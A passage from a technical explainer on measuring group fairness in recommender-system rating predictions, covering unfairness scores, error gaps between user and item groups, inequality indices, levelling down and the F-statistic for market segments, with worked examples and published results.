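The prediction $c$ cancels out. A model that predicts 5 stars for every film therefore has the same value unfairness as one that predicts each film's average rating. In both cases, the value unfairness for a film is the difference between women's and men's average ratings of it. The other three measures depend on $c$. If the women's average is 4.0 and the men's is 3.5, predicting 5 for everyone gives an overestimation and absolute unfairness of 0.5 and an underestimation unfairness of zero. Predicting 3.75 gives an absolute unfairness of zero and 0.25 for each of the other two.

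In Farnadi and colleagues' results, the simplest model, which uses only the average ratings of users and films, was less accurate than matrix factorization (RMSE of 0.997 against 0.944) but had slightly lower value unfairness (0.385 against 0.395). Anyone comparing models on these measures therefore also needs their accuracy figures.

The names of the measures can lead to a similar mistake. A system that overestimates ratings by the same amount for both groups has an overestimation unfairness of zero, yet both Farnadi and colleagues and Fang and colleagues describe this measure as large when a system constantly predicts ratings that are too high.

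### Which group is worse off

Swapping the two groups leaves all four scores unchanged. Value unfairness and underestimation unfairness are both 0.5 if a model underestimates women by half a star on every film and makes no other errors. Both are also 0.5 if it underestimates women by half a star on half the films and men by half a star on the other half, again with no other errors. Yao and Huang call the groups "disadvantaged" and "advantaged", but the researcher assigns these labels, and the scores do not show whether they are right.

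Farnadi and colleagues conclude from these scores that their rule-based models are better at avoiding underestimation of women's ratings and that matrix factorization is better at avoiding overestimation of them. The scores cannot support a claim about women in particular, and they also contradict the comparison between models. All but the simplest rule-based model had higher underestimation unfairness than matrix factorization (0.177 to 0.210, against 0.139 to 0.145) and lower overestimation unfairness.

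Reporting each group's average signed error alongside the scores would fix this. In the example with half the films each, both groups would have an average of −0.25. In the other, the women's average would be −0.5 and the men's would be zero.

### Items with few ratings

Each item counts equally in the four scores, however many people have rated it. Suppose one film has ratings from 250 women and 250 men, whose average errors differ by 0.05, and another has ratings from one woman and two men, whose average errors differ by 1.0. The value unfairness over the two films is 0.525, and almost all of it comes from the second film's three ratings. Yao warns that estimates for individual items are likely to be inaccurate when ratings are very sparse.

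This may partly explain why the same method gets very different scores in different studies. Yao and Huang's matrix factorization had a mean squared error of 0.887 on MovieLens (an RMSE of 0.942), and Farnadi and colleagues measured an RMSE of 0.944 for it. The accuracy is practically identical, but value unfairness was 0.234 in the first study and 0.395 in the second. Farnadi and colleagues followed the same steps to select the data and got almost the same number of users (2,965 against 2,953) but about 300 more films (1,305 against 1,006). If the additional films have few ratings, they would hardly affect the RMSE, which counts every rating equally, but they would make up nearly a quarter of the films in the value score. A different split between training and test ratings could have a similar effect.

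Weighting each film by its number of ratings reduces the problem. With $n_j$ test ratings for item $j$, weighted value unfairness is

$$\frac{\sum_j n_j\,|a_j-b_j|}{\sum_j n_j}$$

For the two films above, this is (500 × 0.05 + 3 × 1.0) / 503, or about 0.06. But the total number of ratings is not always the right weight. If 499 men and one woman have rated a film, the women's average error is one person's error, yet the film still gets a weight of 500. A weight of $n_A n_B/(n_A+n_B)$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of ratings from each group, accounts for this. It is 125 for the film with 250 ratings from each group, but only about 1 for the film rated by one woman.

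Both kinds of weighting give popular items more influence. That makes sense for measuring how often a rating comes with an unequal error. It is less suitable for checking whether a system misjudges women's interest in courses that few women take, because those courses would count for very little. In that case it may be better to keep equal weights, leave out items with fewer than some minimum number of ratings from either group, and report how many items that excludes.

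Some items have test ratings from only one group, so the other group has no average. Neither Yao and Huang nor Fang and colleagues explain how to handle these items. One can skip them or treat the missing average as zero, and the results can be quite different. If the only test rating of a film comes from a woman whose prediction was 1 star too high, the film is either left out of the calculation or adds a value unfairness of 1.

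### More than two groups

*A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* points out that the four measures work only for two groups. In their course example, Yao and Huang divide people into women and men, and they mention that one could also group women with people of all non-binary identities and compare them with men. Merging groups in this way hides any difference between the merged groups.

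For more than two groups, one can replace the difference $|a-b|$ with a measure of spread. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) collects ten such measures, including the range (highest value minus lowest), the standard deviation and the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. The paper applies them to the quality of recommendation lists, which is never negative. Some of these measures don't work for signed errors, which can be negative. For example, the Gini index divides by the average of the values, so it is undefined if three age groups have average errors of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, because their average is zero.

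The range works well with signed errors. For two groups it equals $|a-b|$, and in this example it is 1.0. The range of the errors is also the sum of the range of the overestimates (0, 0 and 0.5) and the range of the underestimates (0.5, 0 and 0), which are both 0.5. Standard deviations do not add up in this way. The standard deviation is about 0.41 for the errors, but about 0.24 for both the overestimates and the underestimates, which sum to about 0.47. However, the range depends only on the two most extreme groups, while the standard deviation uses all of them.

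Using more groups leaves fewer ratings for each. Rampisela and colleagues combined gender, three age brackets and whether people were working, which split their 620 MovieLens test users into 12 groups. The largest had 279 members and the smallest 2. Most films would have no test rating from a group of two, so an item-by-item comparison would have to exclude either those films or the group.

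## Comparing the size of prediction errors between user groups

Errors in opposite directions can cancel in value unfairness and the scores derived from it. Group error gaps avoid this by removing the errors' signs before averaging. A group's RMSE and MAE use the same formulas as before, applied only to that group's test ratings. Its mean squared error (MSE) is the square of its RMSE.

The gap is the difference between two groups in any one of these error measures. In the earlier example, with errors of +2 and −2 for the women and +1 and −1 for the men, the RMSE gap is 1. The gap uses every test rating, because films don't need ratings from both groups. Boratto and colleagues keep the sign of the difference, so it shows which group has the larger errors. They call the gap "demographic parity", although elsewhere that name usually means equal predictions.

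MAE and RMSE can disagree about which group is worse off. Suppose every prediction for the women is off by 1 star, while three of the four predictions for the men are perfect and the other is off by 2.4 stars. The MAE is 1 for the women and 0.6 for the men, but the RMSE is 1 for the women and 1.2 for the men. RMSE is the better choice if one very bad prediction does more harm than several slightly wrong ones.

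A gap in MSE is also a different number from a gap in RMSE:

$$\text{MSE}_A-\text{MSE}_B=(\text{RMSE}_A-\text{RMSE}_B)(\text{RMSE}_A+\text{RMSE}_B)$$

When both groups have an RMSE of about 0.9, the MSE gap is about 1.8 times the RMSE gap, so gaps from studies that use different metrics need to be converted before they are compared.

Like the repaired absolute unfairness, error gaps miss the unfairness in the physics course example, where the MSE is 1.44 for both groups.

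### More than two groups

Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2018), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, extended the comparison to any number of groups by taking the variance of the groups' MSEs. With $G$ groups whose MSEs are $L_1, \dots, L_G$, they write it as a sum over all pairs:

$$\frac1{G^2}\sum_{k<l}(L_k-L_l)^2$$

With two groups, this variance is a quarter of the squared gap, so it gives no information beyond the gap. With more groups, there are several ways to summarize the differences. The table shows seven of them for a model whose MSEs for four age groups are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2. It also shows them for a model that doubles each of these MSEs and for one that adds 0.9 to each.

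| Measure | Original model | Errors doubled | 0.9 added to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.035 | 0.14 | 0.035 |
| Standard deviation | 0.187 | 0.374 | 0.187 |
| Worst group's error | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Gini index | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| Theil index | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| Atkinson index | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.005 |

The pairwise differences between the original errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. Their squares add up to 0.56, and dividing by 16 gives the variance, 0.035. The Gini index is the sum of the differences, 1.6, divided by 16 times the average error, 0.9. The Theil index is the average of $(L/\mu)\ln(L/\mu)$ over the errors $L$, where $\mu$ is the average error. The version of the Atkinson index used here is 1 minus the ratio of the errors' geometric mean to their ordinary mean.

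Economists apply the Theil and Atkinson indices to incomes, and both divide by the average, as the Gini index does. Doubling every value therefore leaves all three unchanged. This makes sense for income inequality, but doubling everyone's error makes the service much worse. Adding the same error to every group halves the Gini index. The model in the last column is fairer than the original by all three indices, although it is worse for all four age groups.

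The Atkinson index also gives extra weight to very low values, which are the worst outcomes for incomes but the best for errors. If three groups have an error of 1.0 and the fourth has 0.2, the index is 0.164. If the fourth has 1.8, the index is only 0.035. The range is 0.8 in both cases, but the index is almost five times as high when one group gets unusually good predictions as when one gets unusually bad ones. The range or standard deviation is therefore easier to interpret for errors, provided that each group's error is reported beside it.

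### Systematic bias and unpredictability

A group's errors can be large because the model is wrong about the group in a consistent direction or because the group's ratings are hard to predict. Let $m$ be the group's average signed error. Each error $e_k$ is then $m$ plus a deviation, $e_k = m + (e_k - m)$, and its square is

$$e_k^2 = m^2 + 2m(e_k-m) + (e_k-m)^2$$

The deviations $e_k - m$ average to zero, so the middle term disappears when all the squares are averaged. This leaves

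$$\text{MSE} = m^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

Two models can therefore have the same error gap for different reasons:

| | Signed errors | Average squared | Variance | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, either model | −0.5, +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Women, model 1 | −1.5, −0.5, −1.5, −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Women, model 2 | −1.5, −0.5, +0.5, +1.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Model 1 underestimates the women's ratings by one star on average. Adding one star to each of their predictions cuts their MSE to 0.25 and closes the gap between the groups. The same correction would raise the women's MSE under model 2 from 1.25 to 2.25, because adding any constant $c$ to those predictions increases the MSE by $c^2$. Improving model 2 for women requires more information about them, such as more of their ratings, or more vector entries to describe their tastes.

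Removing gender from the model may instead increase the error. *Improving Group Fairness in Tensor Completion via Imbalance Mitigating Entity Augmentation* (2025), which concerns a generalization of matrix factorization, warns that making the vectors independent of such attributes can have this effect because the attributes are often useful for prediction. Ekstrand (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, argues more generally that the remedy should depend on the particular problem.

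Some of the variance may be impossible to remove, for instance when people give the same film different ratings on different days. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, write that unequal quality is not always unfair, since some users have few past interactions and others have very specific tastes. They suggest weighting each comparison between users by how similar their histories are. For groups, this would mean comparing women with men who have rated a similar number of similar films.

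A model whose errors have a high variance can still be biased, however. If it overestimates women's ratings of science fiction by a star and underestimates their ratings of musicals by a star, its average error can be zero, and these biases then show up only in the variance. Each film's errors can be split in the same way, into an average that shows the bias on that film and a variance that shows how much the model misses about individual women.

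### How large the gaps are

Boratto and colleagues measured RMSE gaps for a range of models on MovieLens 1M under a common procedure. They used each person's most recent fifth of ratings as test ratings and divided the age brackets into two groups of roughly similar size. These are the results before any attempt to reduce unfairness:

| Model | Overall RMSE | Gender gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
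| Average ratings, no personal taste | 0.905 | 0.032 | 0.051 |
| Ratings by similar users | 0.896 | 0.035 | 0.047 |
| Matrix factorization (FunkSVD) | 0.881 | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| Ratings of similar films | 0.865 | 0.034 | 0.039 |
| Neural network on a graph of users and films | 0.895 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

The errors were smaller for men than for women in every model. They were also smaller for the age group with fewer members. These gaps are about 4% to 6% of the RMSE. Members' overall errors do not seem to have shrunk much since. The matrix factorization that Chen and colleagues trained on 33 million MovieLens ratings in 2026 had an RMSE of 0.91 on their own test cases.

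The gender gap barely depends on the model. Even the model that ignores personal taste has a gap of 0.032, so the cause probably lies more in the ratings than in how matrix factorization represents women. Bias against women as a whole is also unlikely to explain the gap. For matrix factorization, an RMSE gap of 0.032 corresponds to an MSE gap of about 0.056. If the men's average error were zero and both groups' errors had the same variance, the women's average error would have to be about 0.24 stars to produce this gap (0.24² ≈ 0.056). The difference between women's and men's average ratings in these data is much smaller than that.

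A correction that Boratto and colleagues tested supports this reading. It adds each group's average error in the training data back to that group's predictions. On MovieLens, the gender gap stayed at 0.030 for one model and 0.034 for another. The correction can only remove bias that also appears in the training data, but a consistent underestimation of women's ratings should appear there. Most of the gap must therefore come from the variance, which can include overestimates for some films and underestimates for others.

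Minority groups do not always get worse predictions. Boratto and colleagues also used data from 268 listeners on the music site Last.fm, with play counts converted to ratings from 1 to 5, and found that the smaller gender group had the smaller errors. The gap between genders was between 0.014 and 0.047 for most models, but about 0.15 for the two models with by far the largest overall errors.

More recent figures for star ratings are scarce, partly because the newer MovieLens files contain no demographic information. Language models can also predict ratings, usually from a prompt that lists a person's past films with their genres and ratings and asks for a single number for the next film (*Do LLMs Understand User Preferences?*, 2023). In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026), the best such method had a mean absolute error of 0.62 on the ratings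 of 500 users from MovieLens 32M, but those users' gender is unknown.

Studies of other kinds of ratings do have demographic data. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 language models judge how polite, intimate or offensive a text is on a five-point scale. They compared the distribution of each model's answers with the distribution of ratings from each group of people. They measured the distance between the two distributions as the area between their cumulative curves, the same measure Kamishima and Akaho used to compare two groups' predictions. They divided this distance by 4, its maximum, and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 1 means a perfect match.

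The gender gap in this score was below 0.01 on average, or less than 0.04 of a step on the five-point scale. The gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 (about 0.36 of a step) for models without instruction training and 0.047 (about 0.19 of a step) for models trained to follow instructions. Both kinds of model were closer to the White raters. Most texts had only about six ratings, and a group with few raters has a more uneven distribution, which is harder to match. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of raters and with a measure that ignores spread.

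Occhipinti and colleagues also tested telling the model whose judgement to predict, as a remedy. On average this changed little for the instruction-trained models, because it moved predictions closer to the ratings of majority groups but further from those of minority groups. These opposite effects were largest for offensiveness. An earlier study, *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023), had also found little difference by gender, and only one model had a significant gap in its errors on offensiveness.

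*MOS-Bias* (2026) examines gender gaps in software that predicts how listeners will rate the quality of recorded speech. The model learned from the average rating of all listeners and received no information about gender. Its MSE was 0.372 against the men's average ratings and 0.430 against the women's. The corresponding RMSEs are 0.61 and 0.66, a gap of about 0.05, which is slightly larger than the gender gap on MovieLens. When the ratings were averaged over each speech system instead of each recording, the MSEs were 0.141 and 0.194. An average over fewer listeners is noisier, so if fewer women than men rated each recording, part of this gap would exist even if the model fitted both groups equally well.

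The direction of the gap can also differ between tasks. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested on judging the attractiveness of faces in photographs predicted women's ratings slightly better than men's. It measures this by correlation, which is unaffected by a constant bias, such as predicting every rating from one group one point too high.

### Levelling down

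An error gap can close because predictions improve for the worse-served group or because they get worse for the better-served group. Closing it by harming one group without helping the other is called levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) connects levelling down with strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is valuable in itself, so that making everyone worse off can be acceptable if it makes them equal. The paper argues that methods which enforce group fairness measures can be expected to level down in at least some cases.

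The results of Boratto and colleagues contain an example. They re-tested a 2018 method that balances the training data by randomly sampling the ratings so that women and men are equally represented. With matrix factorization on MovieLens, the gender gap shrank from 0.032 to 0.023, but the overall RMSE rose from 0.881 to 0.894. They do not list the two groups' errors, but one can estimate them. If women supply a quarter of the ratings, then

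| | Men's RMSE | Women's RMSE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 0.873 | 0.905 | 0.032 |
| Balanced training data | 0.888 | 0.911 | 0.023 |

The error rose slightly for women and by more for men. The overall error rose by 0.013 and the gap fell by only 0.009, so the women's error must have risen whatever their share of the ratings. The same is true of the three other models that Boratto and colleagues trained on balanced data, where the overall error also rose by more than the gap fell. The errors probably rose because balancing the data by sampling leaves fewer ratings to train on. Boratto and colleagues describe the changes in accuracy as insubstantial. They are small, but the improvement in the gap is also small.

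Levelling down also occurs in recommendation lists. *Privacy-Preserving Orthogonal Aggregation for Guaranteeing Gender Fairness in Federated Recommendation* (2024) reports that an earlier method aiming for uniform quality across groups learned more slowly for men on two MovieLens data sets. It attributes this to the method limiting how fast recommendations can improve for the larger group.

However, a gap can be narrowed without making predictions worse for any group. Rastegarpanah and colleagues added a few invented users to the training data and chose their ratings to reduce the variance of the groups' MSEs. In a test with film genres as the groups, adding five invented users for every 1,000 real ones cut this variance from 0.0088 to 0.0035 on the test ratings. The RMSE fell for every genre, and it fell most for documentaries and horror films, which had the largest errors at the start.

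A gap score cannot distinguish between these outcomes, so the simplest safeguard is to report every group's error before and after a change. Someone who needs a single score can use the worst group's error instead of the gap. Suppose two groups have errors of 0.8 and 1.0. One change makes both errors 1.0, and another reduces them to 0.6 and 0.95. The first change gives the smaller gap but helps neither group. The second helps both, and its worst group's error is lower, at 0.95 against 1.0. Some methods minimize the worst group's error directly. *Improving Group Fairness in Tensor Completion* describes one that Kassab and colleagues developed for matrix factorization.

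The worst group's error has a weakness of its own, because the worst group may simply be the hardest to predict. A model could then spend most of its capacity on predictions that can hardly improve. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) avoids this with regret, which is a group's error minus the lowest error that a model of the same size could achieve for that group alone. Principal component analysis compresses data into a few dimensions, much as matrix factorization does. Suppose the women's error is 1.25 and the best achievable is 1.20, while the men's is 0.50 and the best achievable is 0.25. The women have the larger error, but the men have the larger regret, 0.25 against 0.05, and so more to gain from a different model. The method minimizes

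$$\text{overall error} + \lambda \cdot \text{largest regret of any group}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much overall accuracy to trade for protecting that group.

Regret is harder to calculate for ratings than for principal component analysis, which has a known optimum for each group when the data are complete. Most cells of a rating grid are empty. One could train a separate model on women's ratings alone, but it would have less data than the shared model and might predict women's ratings worse. Its error would then be a poor estimate of the lowest achievable error, and the regret could even be negative.

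### Differences within a group

Two groups can have the same average error even when errors differ widely between the people in each group. If half the women and half the men have an MSE of 0.2 and everyone else has an MSE of 1.4, both groups average 0.8 and the gap is zero. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela and colleagues examined how far group scores hide such differences, but they measured the quality of recommendation lists rather than rating errors.

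The data came from MovieLens 1M, a set of job applications, and listening records from Last.fm, which had 620, 523 and 16,611 test users respectively after cleaning. Three attributes defined the groups in each data set. For the job applicants, these were degree, years of experience and field of study, which produced 36 groups with a median of only 7 members. Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters made recommendations from each person's recent history, once with the three attributes in the prompt and once without, for a total of eight runs per data set.

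Rampisela and colleagues scored each list of ten items with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when items the person went on to choose appear near the top. They compared the groups' scores using nine measures from earlier research: the average score of the worst-scoring quarter of groups, the range, the standard deviation, the mean absolute difference between groups, the Gini index, the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean), the F-statistic, and two measures from information theory, Kullback-Leibler divergence and generalized cross entropy. They added the Atkinson index as a tenth. To compare individuals, they used the standard deviation, the Gini index and the Atkinson index.

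The MovieLens results for the four models without attributes in the prompt were:

| Model | Average NDCG | Gini, 12 groups | Gini, individuals | Standard deviation, individuals | Generalized cross entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.231 | 0.130 | 0.705 | 0.330 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.207 | 0.255 | 0.721 | 0.308 | 0.239 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.200 | 0.248 | 0.736 | 0.309 | 659.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.140 | 0.255 | 0.799 | 0.262 | 0.112 |

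GLM-4-9B had the best lists and the smallest Gini index between groups, 0.130, but its Gini index between individuals was 0.705. Much of this difference arises because NDCG gives a score of zero to any list with no relevant films. 62.3% of its users got such a list, and a Gini index cannot be lower than the share of people who score zero. Averaging within each group hides these zeros by mixing them with higher scores.

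Individual inequality was worse than group inequality on the music data too. As Rampisela and colleagues increased the number of attributes used to split people from one to three, the differences between groups generally grew, but most of the inequality remained within groups. No measure of individual fairness ranked the eight runs in the same order as a measure of group fairness on all three data sets, so neither kind of measure can replace the other.

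The standard deviation between individuals was lowest for Llama-3.1-8B, which had the worst recommendation lists, because more of its users got nothing useful. This is the levelling-down problem, and it would also make a model that predicts everyone's ratings equally badly score as fair.

Generalized cross entropy can be a fragile measure. Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have nearly the same Gini index between groups, but their cross-entropy scores are 659.8 and 0.239. The likely cause is that the measure divides by each group's share of the total quality and replaces any share of zero with a tiny number. The published scores fit this explanation closely, because every very large score is a whole multiple of a base value, which is about 95,000 divided by the square of the number of groups. The base value is about 660 for the 12 MovieLens groups, 73 for the 36 groups of job applicants and 113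 for the 29 groups of music listeners. The multiple seems to be the number of groups whose lists contained nothing relevant, which would be one group for Ministral-8B on MovieLens.

The smallest MovieLens group has two members, and about two thirds of Ministral-8B's users got no relevant film. If two users were picked at random, there would be a more than 40% chance that neither got one. So the jump from 0.028 for GLM-4-9B to 659.8 may depend on two people. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) lists division by zero among the common flaws of fairness measures, along with scores whose possible range is unknown and scores that stay close to zero however unfair the system is.

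Rating errors would not produce these numbers. Hardly any group or person has an average error of exactly zero, so the cross-entropy score would seldom become extremely large, and the Gini index between individuals would probably be much lower than 0.7. But a group average can still hide most of the variation. In the test by Rastegarpanah and colleagues, the variance of MSE was 0.1087 between individual users and 0.0088 between film genres. The standard deviations are about 0.33 and 0.09, so errors differed far more between users than between genres, although a comparison with groups of users would be more direct.

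## Comparing errors across item categories and combinations of user and item groups

A model can also treat groups of items unequally. Yao and Huang compared only groups of users and left item groups to later work. They noted that a model might predict ratings more accurately for some items than for others, or consistently over- or underestimate them. Their example is courses whose instructors have different demographic backgrounds.

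### Gaps between item groups

Gaps in average predicted rating, signed error or squared error between item groups, such as horror films and romances, work in the same way as gaps between user groups. With more than two groups, the mean absolute difference summarizes all the comparisons in one number. WarpRec's *Fairness*, a documentation page for a toolkit that evaluates recommender systems, gives the version for predicted ratings:

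$$\frac{1}{\binom m2}\sum_{i<j}|\bar r_i-\bar r_j|$$

Here $m$ is the number of item groups, $\bar r_i$ is the average predicted rating for group $i$, and $\binom m2$ is the number of pairs of groups. If the averages are 3.9 for crime films, 3.5 for romances and 3.4 for horror, the pairwise differences are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so the score is 1.0 / 3, or about 0.33. The page's description mentions user groups, but the formula compares item groups.

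Many films belong to several genres, so their errors count more than once when genres are compared. *Unmasking Gender Bias in Recommendation Systems and Enhancing Category-Aware Fairness* (Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2025) splits each film's weight equally among its genres, so a film that is both romance and crime counts as half a film in each. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) keeps only films that belong to exactly one of the genres it studies. Both papers concern recommendation lists, but either method works for rating errors.

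A gap in predicted ratings between item groups often reflects a real difference in the ratings users give. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, found that popular items receive most of the high ratings in data on films, books, restaurants and local businesses. In MovieLens, about 20% of the films receive about 65% of the ratings. A perfect model would therefore predict higher ratings on average for popular films than for obscure ones. As with groups of users, a model could achieve recommendation independence in this case only by making different errors for the two groups.

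Signed errors show more directly whether a model puts a category at a disadvantage. Suppose a user would give a documentary 4.2 stars and a thriller 4.0. If the model predicts the thriller's rating correctly but underestimates the documentary at 3.8, the thriller ranks first. The documentary's maker loses a viewer, and the user misses the better film. Overestimating a category helps its makers but harms their competitors and the users who follow the recommendation.

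Items with few ratings are especially prone to such errors. If the penalty on large values also applies to the item offsets, a film with $n$ ratings that are all one star above the general average gets an offset of $n/(n+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. This ignores the users' offsets and tastes. With $\lambda = 3$, the offset is 0.99 for a film with 300 ratings but only 0.5 for a film with three. The model therefore underestimates good films with few ratings and overestimates bad ones. Because obscure films have lower ratings on average, it will tend to overestimate them as a group.

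Groups of producers are harder to compare. The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) explains that data on producers' protected attributes are rarely available and that what counts as a benefit to a producer depends on the domain.

### Segments and the F-statistic

Comparing users and items separately can miss differences that appear only when the two are combined. Suppose a shop has test ratings from women and men for products whose pictures show either women or men:

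| Segment | Signed errors | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Women, products shown on women | 0, +1 | +0.5 |
| Women, products shown on men | −1, 0 | −0.5 |
| Men, products shown on women | −1, 0 | −0.5 |
| Men, products shown on men | 0, +1 | +0.5 |

The average error is zero and the MSE is 0.5 for women, for men, and for both kinds of product. Yet the model underestimates how much women like products marketed to men and how much men like products marketed to women.

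Wan, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Marketing Bias in Product Recommendations*, call each combination of a user group and an item group a market segment. They started from a hypothesis in marketing research that people tend to buy products whose public image matches how they see themselves. In a talk on the study, they gave the examples of a woman who wants boxing equipment and a man who wants a bag for a yoga mat. If the advertising puts them off, the data contain few ratings from people like them, and the model may predict their ratings badly.

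To test whether the average error is the same in every segment, Wan and colleagues use the F-statistic from analysis of variance:

$$F=\frac{\sum_s n_s(\bar e_s-\bar e)^2\,/\,(S-1)}{\sum_s\sum_{k\in s}(e_k-\bar e_s)^2\,/\,(N-S)}$$

There are $S$ segments and $N$ test ratings, with $n_s$ ratings in segment $s$. The average signed error is $\bar e_s$ in that segment and $\bar e$ overall. The numerator measures how far the segment averages are from the overall average, and the denominator measures how much the errors vary within segments.

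In the table, every segment average is 0.5 from the overall average of zero, so the sum in the numerator is 8 × 0.25 = 2. Dividing by 3 gives 0.67. Every error is 0.5 from its segment's average, so the sum in the denominator is also 2, and dividing by 4 gives 0.5. F is 0.67 / 0.5, or about 1.33. With many test ratings, F averages about 1 when the segments' true average errors are equal, and values far above 1 are unlikely to occur by chance.

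### Clothing and electronics

Wan and colleagues collected 99,893 reviews of 1,020 products from ModCloth, a women's clothing site, and 1,292,954 reviews of 9,560 electronics products from Amazon. The ModCloth groups are based on body shape. The site showed 838 products only on a model wearing a small size and 182 on both a small and a plus-size model. They classified 30,140 customers as small and 9,395 as large by the average size they bought, with the rest unknown.

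For the electronics, commercial face- and body-detection software classified the product pictures by whether they showed women, men or both. People checked 3,000 of the pictures and found that the software was right 96% of the time when it detected a person, but it detected people in only 53% of the pictures that had them.

Amazon does not publish its customers' gender, so Wan and colleagues inferred it from purchases of women's and men's clothing. They discarded anyone whose clothing purchases were between 40% and 60% men's, and labeled the rest as women or men. This method labeled only 11% of the electronics customers, who wrote 174,124 of the reviews. Some of these labels are probably wrong, since people buy clothes for partners and children. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the method also fails for people whose gender is not binary or who buy clothes that don't match their identity.

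In both data sets, customers bought more products shown on people like themselves than they would have if image and identity were unrelated. Women wrote about 8% fewer reviews of electronics shown only on men than this baseline predicts. But electronics ratings did not differ significantly according to whether the customer's gender matched the product's picture. On ModCloth, large customers gave lower ratings to products shown only on small models. Neither finding proves that the pictures caused the difference, because the data don't record what was in stock or which products each customer saw.

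### Reducing the differences between segments

Wan and colleagues then trained several models and tested them on the latest rating of each customer who had written at least two reviews. Three of the models extend ordinary matrix factorization. One gives more weight to small segments during training, one penalizes differences in predicted ratings between segments, and one penalizes differences in error between groups. The error penalty is the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them, calculated for user groups, product groups, segments or a combination of these.

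| Method | ModCloth MSE | ModCloth F | Electronics MSE | Electronics F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of similar products | 1.398 | 2.568 | 1.529 | 5.099 |
| Ratings by similar users | 1.880 | 3.889 | 2.487 | 1.501 |
| Poisson factorization (keeps predictions positive) | 1.168 | 9.600 | 1.628 | 4.112 |
| Matrix factorization | 1.176 | 9.805 | 1.590 | 3.447 |
| The same, more weight on small segments | 1.290 | 8.402 | 1.615 | 2.769 |
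| The same, penalty on differences in predicted ratings | 1.208 | 9.887 | 1.617 | 4.543 |
| The same, penalty on differences in error | 1.204 | 1.667 | 1.543 | 1.896 |

On ModCloth, penalizing differences in error cut F from 9.805 to 1.667, which is no longer statistically significant, and raised the MSE by only about 2%. On electronics, the penalty lowered both F and the MSE. Wan and colleagues suggest that it helped there because the data are so sparse that ordinary matrix factorization struggles to find a good solution.

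Penalizing differences in predicted ratings did not reduce F on either data set. Actual ratings on ModCloth differ between segments, so equal average predictions again require unequal errors.

### What a low F can hide

The method based on similar users has the lowest F on electronics, 1.501, but by far the worst MSE, 2.487. Wan and colleagues point out that its errors only seem fair. A model can have a lower F if its errors vary more within segments, because that variation is in the denominator. If the errors in each segment of the invented table were 2 stars above and below the segment's average instead of half a star, the segment averages would stay the same, but F would fall from 1.33 to 0.08 and the MSE would rise from 0.5 to 4.25.

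The published results allow a rough correction for this, because the MSE nearly equals the variation within segments when the overall average error is close to zero. If the method based on similar users had the same scatter as matrix factorization, its F would be about 2.3 (1.501 × 2.487 / 1.590). This is still below the 3.447 of ordinary matrix factorization, so scatter explains only part of the low score. But it is above the 1.896 of the model with the error penalty, and it would be statistically significant. The scatter seems to come from a minority of very large errors, because the method's MAE, 0.980, is one of the lowest on electronics.

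The penalty used in training has the same problem, because a model can reduce it by making errors less consistent within segments. The squared-error term discourages this, but the risk is still a reason to check the MSE of every segment after training.

F also depends on the number of test ratings. Ten copies of the invented table would have the same average errors, but F would be about 25 instead of 1.33. A high F therefore means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is large. If the ModCloth test set contained 10,000 ratings, an F of 9.805 would mean that segment averages typically lay only about 0.06 stars from the overall average. Adding the error penalty would reduce this distance to about 0.02 stars. The variation between segments, measured in stars, is easier to compare across data sets than F.

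F compares signed errors, so it does not detect a segment whose errors are larger but cancel out. Wan and colleagues therefore also compared the MSE inside each segment with the MSE outside it. The standard models tended to predict better for the largest segments, especially on ModCloth, where the largest segment was small customers rating products shown on both body shapes. On electronics, the segments with worse predictions were generally those with fewer ratings than expected, such as women rating products shown on men.

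### Rating gaps and recommendation lists

Most people never see the predicted ratings, only the products that a site recommends because of them. Wan and colleagues ranked all products for each customer and looked at the top ten. They then compared each segment's share of these recommendations, $p_s$, with its share of the real purchases that customers had rated above 3 stars, $q_s$, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

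$$D=\sum_s p_s\ln\frac{p_s}{q_s}$$

The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. In the ModCloth segments, 58% of the reviews concern products shown on both body shapes. If all the reviews in the segments were the reference, a system that recommended only such products to everyone would have a divergence of about 0.55.

The table also reports AUC, which measures ranking quality as the chance that a product the customer liked ranks above another product. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

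| Method, on ModCloth | F | Divergence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of similar products | 2.568 | 0.557 | 0.601 |
| Poisson factorization | 9.600 | 0.001 | 0.638 |
| Matrix factorization | 9.805 | 0.015 | 0.817 |
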